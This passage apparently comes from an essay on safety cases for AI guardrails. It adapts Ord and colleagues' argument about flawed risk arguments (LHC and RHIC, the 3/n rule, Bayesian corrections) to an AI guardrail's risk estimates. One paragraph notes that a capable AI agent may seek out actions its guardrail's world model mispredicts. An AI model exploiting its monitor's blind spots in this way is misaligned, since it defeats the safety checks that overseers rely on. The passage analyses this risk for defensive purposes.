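Ord and colleagues do not expect accurate values for P(A) or P(X | not A), so they suggest asking what values would make the risk acceptable and then judging whether those values are believable. For the LHC, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below about 1.5 × 10^(−7). Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 as good as CERN's had a serious flaw, the risk of disaster given a flaw, P(X | not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overconfident to assume that the risk is this low without a further argument.

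That judgement is debatable, because most new physics would not destroy the planet, and a flaw in a safety argument does not make its conclusion false. RHIC had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 10^(−12) per year, which is lower than the original bound. Neither collider has since caused a disaster, but that would be almost as likely if the risk had been one in a million.

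Engineers could in principle estimate P(A) from a track record. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 3,000 comparable world models, all of which held up in use, to show with 95% confidence that at most one in a thousand fails. They are unlikely to have such a record for a new kind of AI system, and it would be unclear which older models were comparable.

They can still find evidence that a model is wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, having other people repeat the calculations, and appointing a separate team to attack the argument. At the waterworks, a model that predicts one minor chlorine alarm a year is suspect if ten occur. Accurate predictions should raise confidence in the model, but only modestly if catastrophes have different causes from minor alarms.

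Unlike the gold nuclei in a collider, a capable AI agent may search for actions whose effects the world model predicts wrongly. This can raise both the chance that the model fails and the chance that its failure leads to harm. Failure rates from bridges, hospitals or physics papers may therefore be too low for such an agent.

### The same correction for a Bayesian estimate

The posterior predictive probability already includes part of this correction. The formula of Ord and colleagues gives the figure of 0.021 in the first waterworks example if A means that the valve theory is right and "not A" means that the sensor theory is right. In their version, "not A" also covers possibilities that nobody has thought of.

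A Bayesian estimate therefore needs a correction of its own. Let B be the statement that the prior and the list of theories are adequate and that the network's output is close to the exact posterior. Suppose the guardrail returns a risk of 10^(−6), its designers give B a probability of 99%, and they put the risk at 10^(−3) if B is false. The corrected risk is

0.99 × 10^(−6) + 0.01 × 10^(−3) ≈ 1.1 × 10^(−5)

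or about eleven times the guardrail's figure. With a limit of 10^(−5), the guardrail would allow the action, although its designers' own beliefs imply that it should not.

If the designers added "none of the listed theories is right" to the list, the correction would still depend on their judgement. Bayes' rule can update the weight of a theory only if the theory gives the data some probability, and this one makes no predictions. The designers would have to invent a probability for the data and another for harm. Bengio's unlimited list of theories makes it less likely that the true theory is missing, but some doubt about B would remain.

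Ord and colleagues note that an argument cannot fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, so neither a proof nor a Bayesian estimate can fully correct itself. Allowing for that possibility takes a further argument, which may also be flawed.

They apply this to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their correction is mistaken and that people should take a report's figure of 10^(−9) at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is really 10^(−6) still gives

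0.9 × 10^(−9) + 0.1 × 10^(−6) ≈ 10^(−7)

which is a hundred times the report's figure.
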